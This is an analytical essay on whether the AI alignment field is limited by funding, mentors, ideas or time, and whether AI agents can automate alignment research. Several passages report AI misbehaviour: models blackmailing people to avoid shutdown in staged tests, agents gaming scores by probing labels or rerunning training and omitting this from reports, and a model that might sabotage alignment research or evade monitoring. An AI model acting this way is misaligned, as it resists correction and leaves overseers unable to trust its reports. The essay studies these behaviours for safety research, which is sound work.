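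This is good evidence that the limit on grantmaking was less strict than it had seemed in the spring. Coefficient Giving had warned in March that its AI grants might not increase dramatically in 2026, but they then roughly tripled. Much of the increase came from larger grants. The awards to Resolution, Redwood and Epoch total about $300 million, nearly a third of the amount expected for the year. Coefficient Giving still says that staff time is the main thing stopping it from doing more. Nobody can know yet whether the faster decisions are as good as the slow ones.

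### Depending on one funder

Coefficient Giving accounts for about three quarters of the 2025 total and a little over half of the total expected for 2026, so its decisions can shape the whole field. Good Ventures has stopped funding several areas, including organisations linked to the rationalist community, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and many think tanks outside the United States. As a private foundation, it can't pay for political campaigns. A project in one of these areas may be short of money while the field as a whole has more than it can use.

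Coefficient Giving itself called for other donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), partly to make the field less fragile. Muehlhauser explains that good organisations have gaps in their budgets because money from other sources is harder to find, which also suggests a need for more donors. The growth of Longview and the OpenAI Foundation should help. But more donors give little protection if their wealth all comes from the AI industry, because a fall in the value of AI companies would reduce all of their budgets together.

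Some critics also see a conflict of interest. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, one of the companies whose behaviour his grantees study. According to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by AsiaOne, he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The non-profit still gains when Anthropic's shares rise.

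### Money from Anthropic's shares

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. The sale could produce far more money for charity than AI safety has ever received. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three sources of this money.

Anthropic has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, a stake worth about $74 billion on 23 November. Employees have pledged shares worth about $23 billion, and the company will add up to three shares for each one they give, depending on how long they have worked there. The fund, the employee pledges and the company's match were together worth about $144 billion at that day's price. Anthropic's seven founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which the Associated Press valued at $112 billion, but the company describes these pledges in its filing as voluntary and revocable.

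Only some of this will go to AI safety, and nobody knows how much. One per cent of the $144 billion would be $1.4 billion, almost as much as all the funders in the table expected to give in 2026. The gifts Anthropic has announced so far are mostly for other causes. They include $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a scheme that places people in non-profits to help them use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. A further $40 million went to a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Employees may choose differently, since many joined the company because of its stated concern with safety, but the charities now seeking their donations work on causes ranging from global health to animal welfare.

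The money will also take time to arrive. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and the founders may have to wait until November. Donors can then leave shares indefinitely in donor-advised funds, which give the tax benefit of a donation immediately but have no yearly payout requirement. The shares may lose value in the meantime. Their price ranged from above $111 to below $88 in the first three days of trading.

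If very powerful AI arrived in the summer of 2027, most of this money could not affect alignment research beforehand. With an extra year, researchers might have received some of it, though they would still need time to hire people and begin their projects. Coefficient Giving likewise says of its own grants that organisations need time to expand, so money today is worth more to them than money in two years.

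Some people want funders to plan for much larger sums. *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety* proposes spending $1 billion to $50 billion a year over two or three years, partly on automated research. *How to spend 100x more on safety* (2025), a talk by the head of Manifund, put spending on AI at 100 to 1,000 times spending on safety. It also put spending by non-profits working on climate change at about $10 billion a year.

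Spending on that scale would very quickly exceed what the field could use. At $500,000 a person, $10 billion would pay for 20,000 people for a year, about 18 times as many as McAleese counted in technical and non-technical work together. *$1 billion is not enough*, which discusses the OpenAI Foundation's plans, reports the objection that giving away $10 billion productively is close to impossible. It replies that the foundation could give to charities such as GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor people. That may be an excellent use of the money, but the reply implies that AI safety could not take all of it.

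### Computing power

Computing power is the easiest thing for a researcher with more money to buy. Training and testing models requires specialised chips, which a laboratory can rent by the hour, and renting more of them lets researchers run tests at the same time instead of one after another. Coefficient Giving now encourages its strongest grantees to ask for larger computing budgets and higher salaries.

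How much difference this makes depends on the kind of research. McAleese calculated from tax returns that total expenses were 1.6 times wages at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, known mainly for mathematical theory, and 3.3 times wages at Redwood Research, which runs experiments on models. The other expenses include taxes, offices and travel as well as computing, but the gap suggests that experimental work can use much more money. If each researcher earns $200,000, a budget of $10 million a year would support about 31 people at the lower ratio and 15 at the higher one.

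Small projects usually spend far more on people than on computing. For that reason, one commenter under *At what level of compute spending will AI Safety research be cut off from being considered effective altruism* thought it very unlikely that needing $10,000 of computing would make a worthwhile project not worth funding. The same commenter would give very little philanthropic money to experiments that rely on computing, because AI companies already run many of them and because, in the commenter's view, such experiments do not address the fundamental problems.

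The field also has limits that more money would not remove. An outside team can rent chips and pay to use a public model, but it can't study the inside of a company's unreleased model unless the company agrees. Even an organisation with all the chips it wants needs people to choose experiments and interpret the results. If a team already has more results than it can analyse, doubling its computing budget would only add to the backlog.

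## Is the field limited by ideas?

Some people think the field is short of questions worth working on, which researchers need in order to make good use of supervisors, money and chips. They call alignment "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the philosophy of science for a field whose members haven't agreed on its central problems, how to study them or what would count as a solution. Adding people to such a field could produce a lot of work on the wrong questions.

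The argument predates the field's recent growth. When there were only about 150 technical researchers, one advocate of expansion wanted tens of thousands of people to work on alignment for decades, because more people would try more approaches and one might be right. A critic replied that nobody knew how to give 10,000 people useful work on alignment, and that a company with a hard technical problem normally assigns its few best people to it. The critic expected a bigger field to explore less, since most newcomers need structure and mentors, and large groups push their members to conform.

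### Wentworth's selection argument

The theorist John Wentworth developed this worry into an explanation of how the field grows. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (December 2024), he assumes that most alignment researchers work on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter for human survival, and asks how this came about.

He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who join a fellowship such as MATS. Alice spends some months on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even if something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. She learns why the problem is hard, sees correctly that she is getting nowhere, and moves into technical governance. Bob works on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a human judge can catch their errors. He produces "toy but tangible outputs", feels he is making progress, and carries on. Funders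 can see that Bob has finished something but can't easily tell whether it makes a catastrophe less likely, so they keep paying him. Over the years, people accumulate in the areas where results come quickly.

The effect can be strong even if everyone is honest. Suppose 50 newcomers start on hard problems and 50 on easy ones, and each year 60% of those on hard problems give up, compared with 10% of those on easy ones. After three years, about 3 people are still working on the hard problems and 36 on the easy ones.

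Wentworth thinks many newcomers also give up on hard problems before trying them. His third character, Carol, notices that an AI system could tamper with its sensors so thoroughly that their feedback couldn't be trusted. She briefly wonders whether she could do without that feedback, sees nowhere to start, and goes back to something easier. She may tell herself that the easier version is a useful step, or that future AI will handle the rest. In his account, AI companies choose theories in a similar way. A chief executive who intends to race towards powerful AI will favour the adviser whose theory leaves some room for racing.

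If selection were the only problem, growth would be wasteful but would still help. In the example above, doubling the intake doubles the number of people who persist with hard problems, from three to six. Wentworth's pessimism about growth rests more on his claim that the field recruits people who can't get started on those problems. He blames recruiting through university effective altruism clubs. He thinks progress takes roughly the ability and technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, with or without the degree, and he would like such people to form a community mostly separate from the present field.

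His description of the pipeline doesn't fit MATS very well. According to one reply, only about 20% of MATS fellows over the previous four or so cohorts had been undergraduates, and about half of those accepted were working professionals. But these figures don't show that the fellows have the technical background he wants.

### Which problems are the hard ones?

Another commenter pointed out that theorists disagree about which parts of alignment are hard. Paul Christiano, whose writing did much to turn the field towards experiments, once listed 27 disagreements with Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the field's founders and best-known pessimists. If most theorists are wrong about which parts are hard, a researcher who refuses to give up may spend years on a problem that doesn't matter. The commenter guessed that such stubbornness had done about as much harm as pursuing easy problems.

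A third critic compared alignment with the history of AI. Many specialists in language and vision used to dismiss neural networks as shallow pattern matching that made no progress on real intelligence. Making models bigger worked, even though researchers looked down on it and hardly anyone noticed the first major paper on scaling laws, which describe how performance improves with size. The critic thought at least 90% of the papers at a leading machine learning conference were useless for building general AI, so a field can waste most of its effort and still advance quickly.

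Wentworth accepted that most work in any field is poor, but complained that the most influential alignment research was poor too. He suggested asking whether a result would still matter once people had solved the rest of the problem. He was more positive about interpretability, writing that it would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as he expected. So even one of the field's harshest critics thinks that a large part of it could make progress with more time, although he was talking about far more than one extra year.

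### Serial and parallel work

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) illustrates the case for more time with a toy model in which aligning a powerful AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Researchers can split 900 of these into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 consist of four 25-year chunks. People can work on all four at once, but nobody can finish one in less than 25 years.

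If powerful AI is 26 years away, the work can finish with a year to spare. If somebody then brings AI two years closer, leaving 24, the four chunks will each be a year short, and hiring more people can't fix that. Alignment would still fail even if the research that hastened AI also completed all 900 divisible person-years. Soares built the model to answer people who defend capabilities research on the ground that it helps alignment even more than it advances capabilities.

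The model also implies a limit on how many people are useful. Four people each work on one 25-year chunk, and 36 others can finish the remaining 900 person-years in the same 25 years. Adding people beyond these 40 would not finish the work any sooner. Below that limit, hiring matters a great deal, since 20 people would need 50 years.

The limit in Soares's model applies to people doing the right work full time. In one version, he supposes that only 10% of researchers do the right work, and only half the time, so the field needs 20 researchers to get the equivalent of one such person. At that rate, the 900 or so technical researchers of 2025 would be equivalent to 45 people, slightly above the limit. The 350 to 700 doing alignment research in the narrow sense would be equivalent to 18 to 35, which is below it. Soares made up his figures to illustrate a point, so they can't show whether the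 real field has passed the limit.

He expects studies of how models behave to be easy to split up, because many people can observe models at the same time, but conceptual work is hard to split. He thinks a field sometimes builds on a slightly mistaken framework until a new generation learns it well enough to see what is wrong and is young enough to replace it. If alignment needs three such rounds, completing them in 25 years would be fast.

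### What an extra year does in the model

Suppose that all four chunks start today and the field has enough people for everything else.

| Years until powerful AI | Result | Result with an extra year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 years short | 19 years short |
| 23 | 2 years short | 1 year short |
| 24 | 1 year short | Finished just in time |
| 26 | Finished, 1 year to spare | Finished, 2 years to spare |

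In this model, an extra year matters only if it lets the field finish the longest chunk of serial work before powerful AI arrives. Nobody knows how long that work will take or when powerful AI will arrive, so the value of the year is the probability that it does this. If the field is certain to be late, and is equally likely to be late by any amount up to 20 years, that probability is 5%. Someone who accepts the model and expects powerful AI within five years therefore has a reason to want a pause of decades, but hardly any reason to want one of a single year.

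Two of the model's assumptions make it too strict. The first is that unfinished work has no value, although half a theory of how AI models come to conceal their goals might already improve the tests people run. The second is that a chunk always takes 25 years. If luck matters, a single attempt might instead take anywhere from 10 to 40 years, with every duration equally likely. One attempt would then take 25 years on average, but with n independent attempts the first success would come after an average of 10 + 30/(n + 1) years, or 13 years with nine attempts. More people can therefore speed up even serial work, provided they try different things. Much of this gain disappears if newcomers mostly join their mentors' agendas, as the critics of growth fear.

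The right collaborator can also shorten a step that a large group could not. Einstein needed years to reach general relativity, but his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, helped him.

### The case for experiments

Much current research is experimental and easy to divide up, and its defenders think it is working. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, is one of the most optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he recalls being nervous in early 2025 because models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on coding tests, lying and, in staged scenarios, blackmailing people to avoid being shut down.

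His team measures such behaviour with automated audits. One AI agent puts the model in a tempting situation, such as an imminent shutdown that it can prevent only by letting people come to harm, and another model judges what it does. In these audits, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models of that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. The team made some extra training data and prompts to deal with blackmail and similar behaviour. One person did most of the work, and the rate of such behaviour fell to almost zero. If fixes this simple are enough, the field needs people to carry them out more than it needs new ideas.

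A falling score might only mean that the models had learned to recognise a test. Leike reports that his team found a dataset that made Opus 4.5 suspicious of being tested, and that after they removed it, the model was less suspicious and better behaved. That is fairly good evidence against this explanation, but only for one model. A more general objection is that companies will keep training away whatever misbehaviour they can see, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are.

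Leike himself says that the hard problem remains unsolved. Once people can no longer follow what a model is doing, he expects improving it to feel like raising a score that nobody can inspect or fully trust. His team at Anthropic spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", those without clear right answers, made little progress, and doesn't really know why. Anthropic has money, chips and experienced researchers, so ideas seem to have been the limit here. He plays down the wider shortage of ideas because deciding what to try takes very little of his team's research time. But a quick decision can still be important, since a team can choose a project in an afternoon and spend a year finding out that it was the wrong one.

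Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, takes a similar position in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). He thinks most current language models are pretty well aligned, but that the hard part is still ahead.

How much theory the field needs in advance depends on how many attempts it will get. Yudkowsky fears there won't be time for trial and error before general AI arrives. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026), fewer people now think developers must succeed on the first try. It quotes the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who thinks developers can fail many times and learn from it. He doesn't expect any single model to gain a decisive advantage, because new models are expensive and improve slowly during training, and progress so far has been very smooth.

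The history of technology partly supports him. People built telescopes before they had a theory of optics, and steam engines before thermodynamics. ChatGPT followed a long series of small changes to earlier language models, and few people could have predicted which changes would matter. But engineers could recover from a failed steam engine, so these precedents are reassuring only if alignment failures will be recoverable too.

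*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) treats the remaining work as a large number of person-years of effort. It estimates that alignment is harder than the steam engine was but probably easier than the Apollo programme, and that researchers have done perhaps 10 to 20% of the work, though this percentage is a guess. It concludes that the field probably won't finish in time, and recommends both more than doubling the field's growth and buying time. On this view, every useful researcher and every extra year reduces the remaining work, whereas in Soares's model most of them change nothing.

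### Does alignment need a theory of intelligence?

Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, thinks the field gave up too early on understanding intelligence. In *What just happened?* (2026), he describes how it began turning to experiments around the time OpenAI was founded, and gives much of the credit and blame to Christiano. Christiano's central idea was "prosaic AGI", general AI built without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Ngo grants that events have supported this prediction. But he thinks Christiano wrongly treated the study of intelligence as an alternative to aligning such systems, useful only for building a different kind of AI from scratch. Ngo hopes to use agent foundations to align ordinary neural networks. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* (2026) summarises his main complaint, that the field failed to recognise that science advances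 through new concepts, which link together and replace the old way of describing a subject.

In the discussion under *What just happened?*, one reader objected that intelligence is probably too complicated for a theory like those in physics. Ngo answered that people could have said the same about motion before Newton and about life before Darwin. But his examples are all successes, and he admitted that some fields have resisted simple theories. Another reader observed that only a few people have seriously tried to find such a theory of intelligence, compared with the enormous effort put into deep learning. The lack of results so far is therefore weak evidence that no theory exists. The most telling doubt came from a mathematician who supplied the main result for an early agent foundations paper. He loves the subject but sees little connection between it and the AI systems that companies are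 now developing.

If Soares is right about serial time, some experimental work has also had a hidden downside. Around 2021, several safety-minded researchers at OpenAI worked on WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet, partly because they hoped that looking things up would make it more honest. Ngo calls it the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch brought billions of dollars into AI. In Soares's terms, the researchers gained some divisible alignment work but lost serial time. How much they lost depends on how soon somebody else would have released a similar product. One reader thought capabilities were easier to advance than alignment, in which case the researchers may have had no better option.

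### Evidence that would help

It would be useful to know what share of alignment researchers work on agendas less than three years old. The critic of growth quoted earlier claimed that nearly every agenda of the time was at least five years old, while another participant in the same discussion saw an explosion of new groups and agendas. They disagreed partly about labels, since the critic counted eliciting latent knowledge as a new version of scalable oversight, so anyone making the count would first have to define "new". Debate and the other main proposals for scalable oversight date from around 2018, but emergent misalignment appeared only in 2025, and its rapid growth shows that the field can still start a new line of research and move people into it. Wentworth could reply that emergent misalignment is another problem where results come easily.

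Knowing who started the newer agendas would also help. If recent fellows started many of them, growth is producing ideas as well as labour, but if nearly all came from people who were already in the field ten years ago, newcomers are mostly carrying out other people's plans. Employers' preference for iterators over connectors is weaker evidence, because MATS interviewed only organisations that already had an agenda.

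A fellowship programme could test Wentworth's argument against its own records. If the argument is right, fellows who start on problems the programme's theorists consider hard should leave those problems much faster than other fellows leave theirs, even when mentors rated both groups equally able. Silva's counts of conference papers are only weak evidence. They show a shrinking share for agent foundations, as Wentworth would expect, but they leave out the Alignment Forum.

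Experimentalists could test their own case by applying alignment methods that worked on the models of 2023, unchanged, to the strongest models of 2026. If most still work, current research is producing methods that last. If each generation of models needs new methods, an extra year spent refining the current ones may be worth little by the time very powerful AI arrives.

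## Can AI labour remove these limits?

Headcount is a weaker measure of what a field can do than it was in 2023, because AI agents now write much of the code and run some of the experiments. METR tracks what models can do by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and finding the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Automating AI Research* (2026), from Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter Import AI, puts that length at about 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by May 2026.

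Researchers who once asked a model for a few lines of code can now give it a day's programming. Their output has grown much less than the length of the tasks, because someone still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. A person-year in 2026 probably produces more alignment research than one in 2023, but nobody has measured how much more.

### Agents on problems with a score

The best evidence that AI can do alignment research comes from two Anthropic experiments. In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported giving nine agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI that is smarter than they are. The team scored each method by the share of the performance gap it recovered:

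(trained model − weak teacher) / (model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

A method scores 0 if it leaves the strong model no better than its teacher, and 1 if the model does as well as it would when trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23, while the agents reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, which cost about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

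That score overstates what Anthropic gained. One of the agents' two most promising methods also worked on mathematics and coding data, but the other failed on coding. When the team tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the improvement was half a point, which could have been noise. Some agents also cheated by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose, which revealed the correct labels. None of the researchers had predicted how the agents would cheat.

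The second experiment, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covered ten known failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each failure, five agents proposed training methods, tried them on a small model and built on each other's results for up to 48 hours. A method's score was the geometric mean, across several benchmarks, of the share of the gap it closed between the untrained model and a perfect result. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, while an ordinary average would give it 60%.

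*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), in the version on Anthropic's website, reports that the best methods closed from 26% of the gap for sycophancy to 96% for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The methods also helped on a benchmark that the agents never saw and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience each had up to eight hours to write down an idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers covered, taking 6.4 hours on average. The contest favoured the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The difference in cost is more striking, since an agent cost about $4 an hour to run and the researchers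 were paid $150 an hour.

In a further test, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training. This is good evidence that AI can take over routine alignment work, although the early version had already had some alignment training. It is weak evidence that the resulting model would be safe, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures.

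### Agents without a score

Agents do much worse when nobody gives them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who had written those papers to grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional money for computing. The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

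The agents handled all the engineering, including debugging rented machines and running hundreds of experiments. But they abandoned their most ambitious ideas after quick tests on very small datasets. One had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half of their budgets for model use. A repeat of one project with a different model failed in much the same way. The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them.

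Epoch AI's test was broader in one way, since it compared agents' work with a specific human invention, a recent training method the agents had not seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each to invent a training method. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's achieved nothing useful. Both models reran nearly identical training to try for a lucky score. Fable 5 mentioned this only briefly, and Sol did not mention it.

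Newer models that had probably seen the human method during training still did not match its results, which suggests that the agents had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. These results will soon be out of date, but the contrast with the Anthropic experiments probably has more to do with the tasks than with the models, because Kirgis and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did well for Chen and colleagues.

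### Why most alignment questions are hard to check

Software verification shows how far AI labour can go when checking is automatic. In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Its partner was Theorem, the company that Gross and Agrawal founded. Verifying a single operating system kernel had once taken 20 person-years. A proof checker accepts or rejects each proof, so nobody has to trust Claude or follow its reasoning. People only need to check that the theorem states what they want, for example that a program can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size.

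Alignment researchers can seldom write such a theorem, because nobody knows how to state formally that a model is not deceiving its users. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers also cannot put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and wait to see whether it does. They have to use substitutes, such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then judge how much the results reveal about the powerful model. Experts can all err in the same direction when they make that judgement.

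### What happens to mentors, money and ideas

Agents already do much of the work that supervisors used to give to junior researchers. An experienced researcher with no time to train ten recruits could give the experiments to ten agents instead. When results can be scored, this seems to save senior researchers a good deal of time. Wen and colleagues report that they spent far less time checking the agents' methods than they would have spent inventing those methods themselves.

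AI saves less time on open-ended work, because a supervisor who can't trust the write-up has to go through the experiments. AI may raise demand for senior judgement while lowering demand for juniors, which fits MATS's finding that experienced engineers get more out of AI tools. It may also reduce the future supply of seniors, who learn judgement partly by doing junior work. In the simple model of mentor growth, halving the number of people each mentor trains cuts growth from 17% a year to 11%. This slower growth would have little effect if very powerful AI arrived in two years, but a large effect if it took ten.

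Funders can also buy AI labour with almost no hiring. At $22 an hour, $10 million would pay for about 450,000 agent-hours, as many hours as 230 people work in a year. Someone has to supply problems that can make use of those hours, with scores that the agents can't easily cheat. Wen and colleagues expect the main limit on alignment research to move from inventing and testing methods to designing evaluations.

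It is less clear whether AI can ease the shortage of grantmakers. The closest evidence comes from Kirgis and colleagues, whose agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers. The reviewers raised many of the objections that human experts later made, but buried the serious ones among minor complaints. One tool recommended accepting early drafts. Since both papers were bad, the experiment can't show whether AI reviewers recognise good work. A grantmaker could plausibly use AI reviewers to find faults in a proposal, but would still have to do the slower work of persuading someone to start a project that nobody has proposed.

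The evidence is weakest for new research agendas. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports METR's latest tests of AI on research work. One task was to design new evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. AI's weakness at designing evaluations matters more if evaluation design is becoming the main limit. However, METR was judging the evaluations for its own purposes, and its standards may be high.

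Prime Intellect, an AI company, likewise found that none of its agents' runs on a training problem produced a fundamentally new method. In the Anthropic experiments, agents tended to follow the existing literature. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that dates from 2023. When Chen and colleagues required two agents to produce novel methods, the methods became more original, but they generalised better on one failure and worse on the other.

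AI can still add ideas within an established problem. Agents in the April experiment succeeded with approaches that the researchers had expected to fail. But large numbers of agents could strengthen the bias towards easy problems that worries Wentworth, if the field directs them to wherever they score well. Agents do best on problems with quick, visible results, and those in Kirgis and colleagues' study gave up their hardest hypotheses first.

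### The race with capabilities research

The main objection to relying on AI labour is that capabilities researchers have it too. If AI doubles the pace of alignment research but also halves the time until dangerous systems arrive, the field will have finished no more research by then than it would have without AI. AI labour helps only if it lets people finish more alignment research for each step in capability.

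A simple calculation shows how a faster field can fall behind. Suppose agents can do a share p of some kind of research, and do that part ten times as fast as people, while the rest continues at human speed. The whole then speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/10)

If p is 80% for capabilities research, that research goes 3.6 times as fast, and five years of progress takes 1.4 years. The table shows the effect on alignment research for three values of p. The last column compares the alignment work finished before dangerous AI arrives with the amount people would have finished if AI had helped neither field.

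| Share of alignment research that agents can do | Speed-up of alignment research | Alignment work finished in time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 51% |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 100% |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 147% |

The shares are invented. In the first row, alignment researchers work nearly twice as fast but get only half as much done, so the field would need about twice as many people to get the same amount done.

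Capabilities research may have the larger share at first, because a developer can train a model, test it and try again, whereas many alignment questions have no such test. Chen and colleagues add that some failures may appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, so each experiment on them would take far longer than the paper's 30-minute training runs. They expect alignment to keep improving, but perhaps more slowly than capability.

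The imbalance may be worst in a middle period. Early on, people still do enough of the work to keep either kind of research from getting very far ahead. Much later, AI might judge well enough to automate both. In between, it could transform the research that has clear measures and barely help with the rest, just as systems become powerful enough to need much better safety methods. By the same reasoning, safety research could instead pull ahead, and developers can influence which outcome happens. A company can change the balance directly by having its agents work on alignment. AI might also help companies or governments agree to slow down.

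Evidence on how much AI is speeding up capabilities research is mixed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study. According to its summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), capabilities have been advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI is probably responsible for most of the increase. Readers can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

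According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind, by contrast, said in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that the official description of Gemini 4 Argon, a DeepMind model, lists both of DeepMind's warning thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. But The News International reported in late November that Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior DeepMind executive, had called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

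If the central estimate for Anthropic is right, alignment research there would also have to go twice as fast to get as much done for each step in capability. Nobody has published a comparable estimate for alignment research. The two Anthropic experiments suggest that some parts of it have become far more than twice as fast, but they cover a small part of the field's work.

### Can people trust the research?

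A misaligned model might do alignment research badly on purpose, for example by approving a successor that shares its goals. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that models' research could mislead people even if no model is trying to deceive them. Developers train models to produce work that human reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones reviewers miss. AI systems may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a test for hidden scheming a file name that reveals the test's purpose to the model.

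Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose ten studies each have a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. If all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 20% chance of being false, the chance is 20%. A safety team that treated the ten studies as independent would be far too confident in their results.

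People who favour automation hope to proceed in small steps. Developers would make sure that today's agents are not scheming, use them to study a slightly stronger model, and repeat. Bowkis and colleagues think this could work only if researchers learn to train agents to make judgements that people can't reliably check. One approach is to train agents on similar tasks with known answers and find out when the skill carries over. Another is to split a hard judgement into parts that people can assess, though whoever combines the parts must account for the fact that errors in different parts may be related. They also propose having AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people would have time to examine.

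Monitoring offers some reassurance. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and only one of those 39 ranked in the top three for its problem. They caution that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection. The objection is also weaker if developers can recover from early failures, as Garriga-Alonso expects, because later experiments would then expose some of the mistakes.

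A more cautious approach is to give agents only the problems whose solutions can be scored reliably and leave the rest to people. Wen and colleagues recommend something close to this, so that researchers have more time for vague and risky questions. This approach makes undetected errors less likely, but the hardest part of alignment still depends on the same few experienced people.

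## How much research effort would an extra year add, and does delay compound growth?

An extra year gives everyone in the field another year to work, so the effort it adds depends on how many people there are. Larsen and colleagues built their 2022 case for buying time on this. In the discussion under a copy of their post, *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time* (2022), a reader named Emrik turned the argument into a short calculation. Suppose p people of average ability work on alignment. One of them can spend a year on research and add one person-year. If the same person spends the year delaying AI, and delays it by m years, everybody gets the extra time, which adds m × p person-years. Delaying AI adds more if

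m > 1/p

For the roughly 300 technical researchers in 2022, 1/p is 1/300 of a year, or about 29 hours. For the 1,100 people McAleese counted in 2025, it is about 8 hours, although nearly half of them worked on policy and similar subjects. If the technical field has 900 people, it is just under 10 hours. As the field grows, a shorter delay to AI is therefore enough to add one researcher-year of work. Each additional researcher probably also contributes less, because the others will already have taken the easiest problems.

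Larsen and colleagues roughly estimated that an hour spent on buying time would gain 1.5 to 5 hours of research, adjusted for quality. In a field of 300 people, and ignoring the quality adjustment, each year one person spent on buying time would then delay AI by two to six days. They called several of their assumptions conservative, but were already revising the calculation when they published it.

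Better researchers would have to delay AI for longer to make up for their lost research. Someone who gets ten times as much done as the average would have to delay it by 12 days. Larsen and colleagues therefore advised people with promising research ideas to keep pursuing them. They thought 6 to 12 months of trying was often enough to tell whether someone might become one of the best, but admitted that it was extremely hard to tell which of the top 10% of junior researchers would. If one of those who would gave up research to organise conferences, the field could lose more than it gained.

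Each researcher who switches to buying time has to delay AI by 29 hours for every year of research they give up, which adds up when many people switch for years. Larsen and colleagues wanted to raise the share of researchers who work on buying time from about 20% to about 50%. In a field of 300, that means 90 more people. Over ten years, those 90 people would give up 900 person-years of research and would have to delay AI by three years to make up for it.

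One successful measure could justify a lot of effort, though. The AI Futures Project expects Amodei's proposed waiting period to delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, which would give 900 researchers another 150 person-years. If a campaign took 50 person-years to get companies to adopt the waiting period, it would be well worth the effort, provided they wouldn't have adopted it anyway.

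### Could one person delay AI by a day?

Linch, another reader, doubted that such a small field could slow a much larger one. If 300 people work on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable, then on a naive view buying time is 100 times less efficient than research. Emrik replied that the larger field's size makes both kinds of work harder, so it doesn't affect the comparison. Linch disagreed, arguing that AI companies would gladly adopt an alignment method with almost no drawbacks for them, whereas a request to stop building AI meets more resistance the more people want to build it.

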